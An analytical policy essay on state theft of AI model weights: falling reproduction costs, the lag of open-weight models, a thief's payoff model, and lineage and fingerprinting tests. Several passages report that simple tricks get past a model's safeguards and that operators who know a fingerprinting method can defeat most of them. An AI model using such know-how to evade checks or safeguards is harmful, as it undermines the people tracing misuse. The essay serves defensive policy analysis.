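| Year | Cost to reproduce | Actors willing to pay | Actors to keep out | Yearly enforcement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
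| 0 | $1,000 million | 3 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $500 million | 6 | 3 | $30 million |
| 2 | $250 million | 12 | 9 | $90 million |
| 3 | $125 million | 24 | 21 | $210 million |

A budget of $100 million a year covers enforcement in year 2 but not in year 3 under the same policy. Export controls that doubled the cost of acquisition would delay the figures in the table by one year. Cutting the cost of enforcement to $4 million per actor would help about as much, because the regime would spend $84 million in year 3 but need $180 million in year 4.

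Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing gain only a limited amount of time. A regime can extend that time by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Sytsma doesn't regard failure as inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them.

The length of the window depends on how fast costs fall. If they fall by a factor of *f* each year, a control that multiplies the cost by *k* buys

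log *k* / log *f* years.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a cost that has been doubled returns to its original level in about three months, and one that has been multiplied by ten does so in about eleven. But the 13-fold figure is for the price of using AI, and the cost of training a model may fall more slowly. If training costs fell threefold a year, a doubled cost would take seven or eight months to return to its original level.

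A state can steal weights, train its own model, distil someone else's or download one, and it presumably weighs the expense and risk of each. Better security and lineage tests mainly discourage theft. Once another option gives the state much the same capability with less expense and risk, these measures have little effect on what it can do.

The growing number of actors that Sytsma describes is less relevant to states, since only a few states could plausibly steal from a leading laboratory. Most of the new actors would be companies and criminals. Sytsma also notes that raising costs changes the decisions of actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost. A great power that badly wants the capability is probably not one of them. But falling costs help states as much as anyone else.

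### How far behind the free models are

A state can get a model most cheaply by downloading one with published weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, came out on November 4, 2026, and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier releases were also two to six months behind, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days.

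Other general measures show similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

These figures may understate how far open models lag. An undated post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but can't easily do that with questions they have never seen.

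The gap also seems to be wider in hacking, and hacking ability is one of the likelier reasons for a state to steal a model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind Barry's estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, just below two closed models from April 2026 that scored 162 and 165, while the best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

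*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and used different tests from Epoch AI, so the two results don't show whether the gap has changed since.

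### What is left to steal

If a state had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on the day it came out and needed a month to get it running, it would then have had about five weeks before anyone could download a model with the same general score. If downloadable models were six months behind in hacking, the state would have had five months of advantage there.

In the earlier example, tracing failed to deter a state because the model was worth 60 in secret use and the break-in cost only 50. If a free open model provides 50 of those 60, theft adds only 10 and is no longer worthwhile. The open model prevents a theft that tracing could not, but the state has most of the capability anyway. The state also has less to hide, since anybody can download the same model.

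Countries with no leading AI developer could also pay for access to a closed model, but the supplier's government can cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such countries keep open models as a hedge. A government that has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever Washington decides, which removes one motive for theft.

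In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. Uren's example was a hacker in Ethiopia who was not very skilled but used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Uren thought that by June 2026 the same person could have done it with an open model running on a local computer.

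More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which reports that GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Export controls on the models themselves may not help much. Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that such controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

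### When a few months matter

Uren was writing mainly about ordinary hacking. An intelligence service attacking a well-defended network needs more than the young man in Ethiopia did, and at that level a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In one part, models had to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chose, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards,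 so the results are a fair guide to what a thief would get from a stolen copy.

That advantage didn't last long. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

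But the months in between were useful to defenders. Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, had announced Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks of this kind. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state that had stolen the model in April could have searched for the same flaws alongside them and used those flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release worked, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can repair them. If so, a head start may help defenders less than the 10,000 figure implies, and may give a thief more time to use the flaws.

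Intruders can also stay inside a network long after the method they used to enter stops working, so five months of better hacking might give a state years of access. A weapons programme that takes a decade gains much less from getting a better design assistant five months earlier.

### A gap that keeps reopening

The falling costs Sytsma describes are for a fixed capability that someone has already demonstrated, but the best capability available keeps getting more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of between two and three and a half each year. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

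Whether a short gap makes theft pointless therefore depends on what the state wants. A state that needs a model only to translate intercepted messages can wait for a good enough free one, but waiting would leave a state that wants to keep up with the United States three to seven months behind indefinitely. Hackers with lasting access to a laboratory's systems could repeatedly close that gap by copying each new model.

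The published figures also count the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer finished a model four months before releasing it, and an open model matched it three months after release, a thief who took the closed model on completion would be seven months ahead of someone who waited for the open one.

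The open models' progress partly depends on the closed ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Nobody knows how much of the catching up depends on distillation. If American companies stopped it, open models might fall further behind, and stealing weights would become more attractive.

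### Making use of the delay

A regime that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth its cost. If keeping a capability out of hostile hands prevents $15 million of damage a month and costs $10 million a month, each month is worth paying for, even if the regime collapses at the end of the year. The case is stronger if defenders use the delay to make the capability less harmful when it spreads. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders.

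Both security and tracing look more useful than Uren's conclusion suggests. A laboratory's defences cost roughly the same to run whether ten states want its weights or fifty, although more attempts make a successful theft more likely. Once a lineage test exists, running it on one more public model also costs little. Both are therefore close to the kind of enforcement Sytsma recommends, whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. But tracing does little to delay a state that only wants to use the model in secret.

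Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

Sytsma considers what else an actor needs to turn an AI capability into a particular harm, since these inputs may stay scarce and controllable after the models themselves have spread. For a biological weapon, they might include specialised equipment and people who know how to use it. Restricting them could stop a terrorist group, but many governments already have the laboratories and staff. Repairing vulnerable software protects against both kinds of attacker, as long as the repair is made before the attack.

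## What a state gains and risks by stealing weights

People who disagree about whether tracing deters theft often have different thieves in mind. One may be thinking of a company that wants to sell a chatbot, another of an intelligence service that wants a better hacking tool. The company and the intelligence service would gain different amounts from the same stolen weights, and they have different things to lose.

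### Gains that stay secret

The clearest gain from stealing weights is access to an unreleased model, which a state can't get by paying for an API account through a front company. The wait for a release can be long. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. A state with stolen copies could have used them throughout that debate. Holding a model back for safety therefore makes it a more attractive target, unless its developer also protects it better.

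Americans may overestimate how badly China wants the very best model. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) warned against assuming that China shares the American fixation on the "bleeding edge". American companies refuse to serve China, but China also blocks their services with its Great Firewall, which filters internet traffic. This blocking is weak evidence of what Chinese spies want, though, because the government could still want for its hackers a chatbot that it keeps from its citizens.

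Banerjee rated faster AI research as the highest gain, but today's models probably fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in that example. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a trained model). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's tools are meaningfully speeding up research, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity because research has many other bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the results.

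These assistants also use a lot of computing. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills as high as $23,000 a day. A hundred researchers working at that rate would use about $840 million worth of computing a year, so a state could steal the model and still lack the computing to use it the way OpenAI does.

Stolen weights also give a state little research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. Banerjee suggested that a thief might still get trade secrets by asking the model for them, if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A commenter on the post doubted that developers put such secrets into the training data. Banerjee also thought that anyone able to steal the weights had probably taken many of the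 secrets already.

A thief can also remove a model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy their models safely. A state doesn't have to steal a model to avoid safeguards, since simple tricks already get past those of the open model GLM-5.3 most of the time, but a stolen model would be more capable.

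A state can also use a stolen model for military and intelligence work without outside users. The Cipher Brief article says the Chinese military already uses American open models, and infers that it would use stolen ones too. A state can get all the gains described so far while keeping the model out of public view.

### Gains that outsiders might see

Reselling a stolen model exposes it only to a limited extent. The seller has to let at least one outsider examine it, but the buyer has good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee assumed that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy, which leaves very few customers, and they would need their own chips. Lineage tests might even help the seller. If the original model were available through an API, a buyer could compare its answers with the stolen copy's to check that the copy was genuine.

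Offering a stolen model as a public service exposes it completely. Competing with OpenAI on price would be a problem, and Banerjee expected the victim to respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back. The Cipher Brief article describes a more promising business, in which Chinese companies distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and undercut American prices. The smaller models would need fewer chips, and a test of weight ancestry would not connect them to the original.

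But Chinese companies can already distil American models without stealing any weights. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, the six companies it named extracted billions of tokens this way, which shortened their development times and cut their costs. CNAS adds that American servers generate the answers, which leaves the Chinese companies' chips free for other uses. A company with stolen weights would have to generate the answers itself, but it could distil an unreleased model, and nobody could cut off its access.

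### The cost of breaking in

RAND sorts attackers by the resources behind an operation, and *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the budgets. An ordinary operation by a state's intelligence service costs up to $10 million and takes about a hundred people working for a year. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states can cost up to $1 billion, with about a thousand people working for several years. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so an ordinary operation that succeeds gets a state the weights for far less. A top-priority operation might cost more than training a similar model, but a state that can't buy enough chips may not be able to train one.

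These budgets can overstate what one more theft costs. In RAND's example, a method for taking over a computer through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that has one can use it against many targets, so each additional attack costs much less.

A state can keep using its access to a network only until someone notices. The victim then fixes the vulnerability, warns others and removes the intruder, and the state loses access that may have taken years to build. Banerjee suggested that a thief might get only "one chance" at a laboratory, but doubted this in the same footnote. RAND's evidence supports that doubt. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

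Copying terabytes of weights is riskier than reading a laboratory's email. An intelligence service that can already read the laboratory's code and messages might prefer to keep that access rather than risk it to steal the weights.

A theft can also make the next one harder. Dean's forecast accompanies AI 2027, a fictional scenario of very rapid AI progress in which China steals the leading American model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month. The laboratory then tightens its security, and the government helps it work towards protection against the most capable states. Dean expected this to take about 12 months in all. The scenario can't count as evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A state that expects only one good opportunity has a reason to save it for a better model, but also a reason to hurry if it expects security to improve soon anyway.

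### The cost of being caught

*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper about attackers who secretly tamper with AI models, says that the risk of being identified restrains states, because getting caught hacking American companies harms diplomatic relations and could bring retaliation. It still judges states to be the attackers most likely to try such tampering, so it evidently doesn't treat this restraint as sufficient.

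Punishment can also hurt the country that imposes it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Sanctions hurt most when the target still has something to lose. A company that depends on American chips or customers would suffer badly if Washington put it on the Entity List. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, so Washington can't use that threat against it again.

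### Chips to run the copy

A state that steals a model needs chips to run it, and China has far fewer of the best chips than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips Huawei runs at a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each building from satellite images and used their estimated capacity to work out how much power the computers could draw. Water vapour and the blur of moving fans showed which buildings were running. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales as well, they concluded that the campus was operating about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the earlier 910B.

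That equals about 81,000 (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000) Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI computing. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the operating part of the campus at $6.4 billion and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

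An intelligence service would need only a small part of this. Dean's forecast assumed that a leading model's weights take up about two terabytes. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 16 would be just enough to hold the file, and perhaps 32 could run it with memory to spare. At 32 chips per copy, Horinger's 910C chips could run more than 3,000 copies at once, each able to serve several analysts. If the file were five times larger, the same chips could still run about 650 copies.

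A shortage of chips matters much more for a public service or a large research programme. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how much computing power a country has, and says the United States had roughly ten times as much as China. A stolen model would also compete with existing work for Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* guesses that government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems together use about 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Horinger's capacity.

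Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be especially useful to a thief whose stolen model was built for Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, so moving the model to those chips could take time, and its lead would shrink in the meantime.

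The shortage will probably last for some years. AI chips need fast, scarce memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, an undated forum post, predicts that China will steal the key early models anyway. It argues that the US and China would then differ mainly in computing power, so export controls should cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them.

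A chip shortage, like a lineage test, makes it harder to offer a stolen model to the public but leaves an intelligence service free to use it in secret.

### Two options for the thief

A simple model can combine these gains and costs. Its numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. Let

- *p* be the chance that the break-in succeeds, and *c* its cost, which the thief pays either way;
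- *V* be the value of using the model internally, and *S* the extra value of letting it surface;
- *L* be the penalty if investigators trace the theft and a government punishes it;
- *q* be the chance of that penalty if the thief keeps the model secret, and *r* the chance if it surfaces.

(In the earlier inequality, *S* was the value of secret use, which is *V* here.) The expected payoffs are

keeping it secret: *p*(*V* − *qL*) − *c*

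letting it surface: *p*(*V* + *S* − *rL*) − *c*.

In an example with *p* = 0.3, *V* = 10, *S* = 3, *L* = 8, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.05, keeping the model secret has an expected gain of 0.3 × (10 − 0.4) − 1 = 1.88. Without good lineage tests, *r* might also be 0.05. Surfacing then has an expected gain of 0.3 × (13 − 0.4) − 1 = 2.78, so the thief steals the model and launches a product. If tests raise *r* to 0.9, the expected gain from surfacing falls to 0.3 × (13 − 7.2) − 1 = 0.74. The thief still steals the model but keeps it secret, and the theft's expected gain is about a third lower, at 1.88 instead of 2.78.

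Surfacing is the better option when *S* is greater than (*r* − *q*)*L*, which here means when *r* is below 0.425. But 0.9 is a generous value for *r*, because *r* covers attribution and punishment as well as the test. The earlier chain from theft to punishment gave a probability of about 0.41 for a model that was certain to surface, with each of the other four steps at 0.8. At that value surfacing is worth 1.92, slightly more than secrecy. An excellent test may therefore fail even to make the state keep the model secret if governments don't reliably act on the result.

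To make secret use unprofitable, *q* would have to rise above about 0.83 or *p* fall below about 0.10. Only the lower *p* would stop the theft, because if *q* alone rose, the thief would go back to surfacing and expect to make 0.74. Even certain punishment would leave an expected profit of 0.50, because a penalty of 8 is too small to offset a prize worth 13. Lineage tests make the security target a little easier to reach, since without them *p* would have to fall below about 0.08 to deter this thief.

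Suppose the thief is a company with little internal use for the model, so that *V* is 1. Secrecy loses money. Surfacing pays 0.08 without good tests and loses 1.96 with them, so the tests deter the theft. Because the expected gain without them is so small, raising *r* to just over 0.08 would have been enough. If *S* were 8, the company would expect to make 1.58 without good tests, and deterring it would take an *r* above about 0.71.

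| Thief | Keep secret | Surface, *r* = 0.05 | Surface, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service (*V* = 10, *S* = 3) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 0.74 |
| Company with little interest (*V* = 1, *S* = 3) | −0.82 | 0.08 | −1.96 |
| Keener company (*V* = 1, *S* = 8) | −0.82 | 1.58 | −0.46 |

### What the model omits

The model covers only one attempt, but a state that made five independent attempts at *p* = 0.3 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Later attempts may also be cheaper, because the state already has the tools. If *c* fell to 0.3, security would have to reduce *p* to about 0.03, rather than 0.10, before secret use no longer justified another attempt.

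The calculation also leaves out any penalty for a failed break-in. Suppose investigators identify the culprit in half of the failed break-ins and the victim's government imposes a penalty of 2. The expected payoff from secrecy drops by 0.7 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.7, to 1.18. A penalty of about 5.4 would reduce it to zero, even without a lineage test. These figures hold only if investigators never blame the wrong state. Mistakes would weaken the threat, since a state that had stolen nothing might be punished anyway.

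The prize's value, *V*, is fixed in the model, but real stolen weights lose value as competitors and free models catch up. If *V* halved every four months and a thief needed six months to break in and get the weights running, they would be worth about 3.5 by then, slightly too little to justify the theft. Slowing a thief down can therefore deter one who would eventually have succeeded.

Finally, the model treats a government as one decision-maker. In practice, an intelligence agency might get the benefit of a theft while the trade ministry deals with the sanctions. This hardly matters for secret use, because an agency that ignored the penalty would value the theft at 2.00 instead of 1.88. It matters more for surfacing, because an industry ministry that wanted a national AI product and ignored the penalty would put the payoff at 2.90 however good the tests were. A foreign ministry with a veto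 might stop the same project, and outsiders usually can't tell which ministry will win the argument.

### China, Russia and smaller states

Both options are realistic for China. According to RAND, a former FBI director implied that its hacking workforce is larger than 175,000. It also has enough chips for secret use and some public use, and AI companies with foreign customers, so both *S* and *L* could be large. But Chinese laboratories already build strong models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June 2026 that the American lead was only six to nine months, according to Axios. A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the models China already has. Lineage tests have the best chance of changing behaviour in China's case, because they could make a Chinese company hesitate to release a stolen model, though Chinese intelligence services could still use one.

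We have much less evidence about Russia, and Banerjee's remark about its lack of chips is one of the few that address it directly. If Russia can't run a competitive public service, its *S* is close to zero, and better tests of public models would barely affect its decision about whether to steal. Western governments have also imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022, so they have fewer new penalties to threaten. A stolen model might be worth more to Russia than to China because Russia has no comparable AI industry, although it can download Chinese open models. The most promising way to stop Russia is to secure the weights against theft.

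Smaller states vary widely in their resources. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. It could easily afford an ordinary operation on that budget, though a single top-priority one could cost more than the whole amount. Chips would be harder to get. By early 2025, the United States and China had about 90% of the AI supercomputing capacity that researchers had catalogued. Shilov reported in September 2026 that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips around the world (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A small state could instead rent chips from a foreign cloud company, but running the stolen model on someone else's computers would make the theft more likely to be discovered.

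A small state that relies on American chips or military protection has far more to lose than North Korea does. Even so, with *q* at 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, the penalty would have to exceed about 133, more than 13 times the model's internal value, to deter secret use by itself. The threat of losing American protection might be a large enough penalty if the state believed that Washington would withdraw it over a stolen model.

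## What lineage tests can show about a model within reach

Once a stolen model surfaces, the tests investigators can run depend on their access to it. If they have its weights, they can compare those with the original's, or compare the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. Through an API, they can see only the model's answers and sometimes the probability it gave to each possible next token. A developer that planted secret markers before the theft can also look for those through the API.

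### Comparing weights

*Training Leaves Traces* shows how a comparison of weights works. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through it. To compare two models, the researchers

1. multiply each block's input and output weight matrices together, which gives one square matrix *M* per block;
2. subtract the part of *M* that independently trained models tend to share, leaving *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*, where tr(*M*) is the sum of the numbers on *M*'s diagonal, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is the identity matrix;
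3. pair up the two models' blocks so that their *R* matrices agree as closely as possible, scoring each pair from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same pattern);
4. average the scores.

The researchers tested this on language models of about 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The 21 descendants all scored at least 0.855 and the 24 other models at most 0.004, so any cut-off in between gave no errors. They counted distilled students as non-descendants, and the three in this comparison averaged 0.002. They don't claim a false-positive rate, because they built all 45 pairs around only three original models.

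They also compared Llama 2 with ten public models of the same design. Two light fine-tunes scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored only 0.336, but none of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. The formal statistical evidence is weaker than that gap suggests. An unrelated suspect would outscore *n* other unrelated models by luck with probability 1/(*n* + 1), or 12.5% with seven. Reducing that to 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same design, and a closed model may have none outside its developer's laboratory.

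Other methods also do well on ordinary fine-tunes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.998 between two Qwen2.5 models and their official instruction-tuned versions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that lengthy further training and some kinds of pruning can change the weights enough to weaken such comparisons, as Code Llama's lower score suggests.

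The *modelDNA* software takes about two minutes to check a model with seven billion parameters, and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. Its developers tested it on models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It identified the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 descendants, and wrongly linked none of 107 unrelated pairs.

No errors in 107 pairs is still consistent with a true error rate of nearly 3%. Even a 1% rate would matter in a wide search. The software's database holds 37 base models, and checking one innocent model against all of them would produce at least one false match with probability

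1 − 0.99³⁷ ≈ 0.31.

The real false-match rate may be much lower, since the highest probability for any unrelated pair was 0.66 and the software reports a match at 0.90. Outside the main test, the software also failed to identify the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, a derivative whose developer had restructured the network.

Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so modelDNA estimates which mixture of candidate parents best fits the sampled weights. The developer of Monarch-7B had published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result "ambiguous", because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. It also traced how the proportions changed from layer to layer in another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, with a correlation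 of 0.999 for one type of layer.

These estimates depend on having the right candidates. When the software's developers gave it the immediate parent of AlphaMonarch-7B and two decoys, it assigned all the weight to the parent. When they left the parent out, it assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent. An AI company that suspected someone had merged its stolen model with others could supply its own model as a candidate, but would have to guess the others.

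A model's activations can also show which model it was derived from. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the activation patterns linked to refusing a request. The method needs full access to the weights, so its developers recommend it for platforms that already hold the models or for regulators that can require companies to submit them. It would not help with a suspect model available only through a foreign API.

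### Comparing answers

Language models are bad at choosing random numbers. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used such patterns to identify models from one-word answers.

Bruckner put ten requests, such as naming a random colour or flipping a coin, to 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each. Bruckner then measured how much each pair of models differed in how often they gave each answer, and assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This gave the right family for 59.5% of the 163 models that had a relative in the set, against 18.4% by chance. Collecting the data cost $34.44.

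The method placed Cogito v2.1, which its developer had built on a DeepSeek model, next to three DeepSeek models. But it placed an Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, apparently because Nvidia's later training had overwritten the behavior inherited from Llama. A state that heavily fine-tuned a stolen model might hide the model's origin in the same way without intending to.

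The results were better on the narrower question of whether an API was serving a particular model unchanged. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, Bruckner's test rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. An investigator who used that threshold to look for one stolen copy among 1,000 models would get about 73 false alarms. The test is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely but can't support an accusation by itself. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, including some companies' flagships, so the error rate may not apply to the models a state would most want.

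In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used more information from each answer. They gave each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens it ranked most likely to come next. For each sentence, they divided the number of tokens the two models' lists shared by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists with ten tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. They then ranked the possible parents by their average score over all the sentences.

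They tested the ranking on five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1. Out of 33 candidates, the documented base ranked first in one case and second to a close relative in the other four. These rankings used a layer just before the model's final output, which an API doesn't reveal. With only the five most likely output tokens, which some APIs provide, the method still scored a pair of models from the same group higher than a pair from different groups 87% of the time.

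The average scores show a more serious problem. The last column subtracts the overlap that comes merely from models using common words.

| Relationship between the two models | Average overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

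Separately trained models that had seen the same data looked at least as closely related as a parent model and its child. The top two rows are based on only three pairs each, but Wu and colleagues also found high similarity between other models trained on the same data, including models from different organisations. This kind of test therefore can't refute a company's claim that it merely trained on similar data.

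Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of common lineage than shared knowledge, because any good model may know an obscure fact, but two models are less likely to invent the same wrong answer independently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) scored how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5-pro, which the study treats as sharing weights, scored 0.56, while the median for models from different companies was zero. The method cannot distinguish a model trained from scratch from one built on an older model and then changed substantially.

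### Markers planted in advance

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting markers before anyone steals the model. Most are secret questions with improbable answers, like the passphrase Banerjee described. If an unrelated model had a one in a thousand chance of giving each answer, and the chances were independent, three matches would happen by luck only once in a billion.

Each check reveals a secret question to the suspect model's operator, who can then block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore argued in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* for planting many more markers than earlier methods used. Having more markers also reduces false matches and helps if several holders of marked copies collude to evade detection.

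Ordinary fine-tuning can erase a marker. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) replaced fixed answers with a statistical pattern in the model's writing. In tests on three models of up to about eight billion parameters, the pattern was still detectable every time after fine-tuning, while two older kinds of marker survived at most 40% of the time.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* that a developer can't add markers to a model it has already published. It also can't add them to a copy that someone has already stolen, so a laboratory worried about early theft would have to mark its unreleased versions as well.

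### What distillation leaves behind

In *Training Leaves Traces*, the weight score did not link distilled students to their teachers. These students agreed with their teachers on the most likely next word only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. This was a mild form of distillation, but a student that copied its teacher's behaviour more faithfully would still have its own weights.

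The DeepSeek models in the TokenPrint study got their weights from Qwen or Llama and some of their behaviour from R1. A weight test could find the Qwen or Llama parent but would miss R1. The models' answers may preserve a faint trace of R1. For one of the five models, the closest match was another model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, even though the two had started from different Qwen models. But that match scored 0.47 and the true base scored 0.46, a difference too small to prove much.

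A state that released only a distilled student of a stolen model could attribute any resemblance to ordinary distillation through the public API. That excuse would be weaker if the student closely resembled a model that had never been available to the public. Even then, a released model from the same developer might be similar enough to explain the resemblance.

### When the holder tries to hide the parent

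Most of the results so far come from models whose developers weren't trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods, most of them planted markers, against an operator who was trying to hide the model's lineage. The operator had the weights and knew how each method worked, but didn't know the developer's secrets. For eight of the ten methods, every check failed to identify the model. For the other two, 94% and 65% of checks failed. The model remained useful to ordinary customers throughout.

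A method that fails 94% of the time may still be worth using, because the developer can ask many questions. If each of 50 checks independently had a 6% chance of working, at least one would work with probability

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

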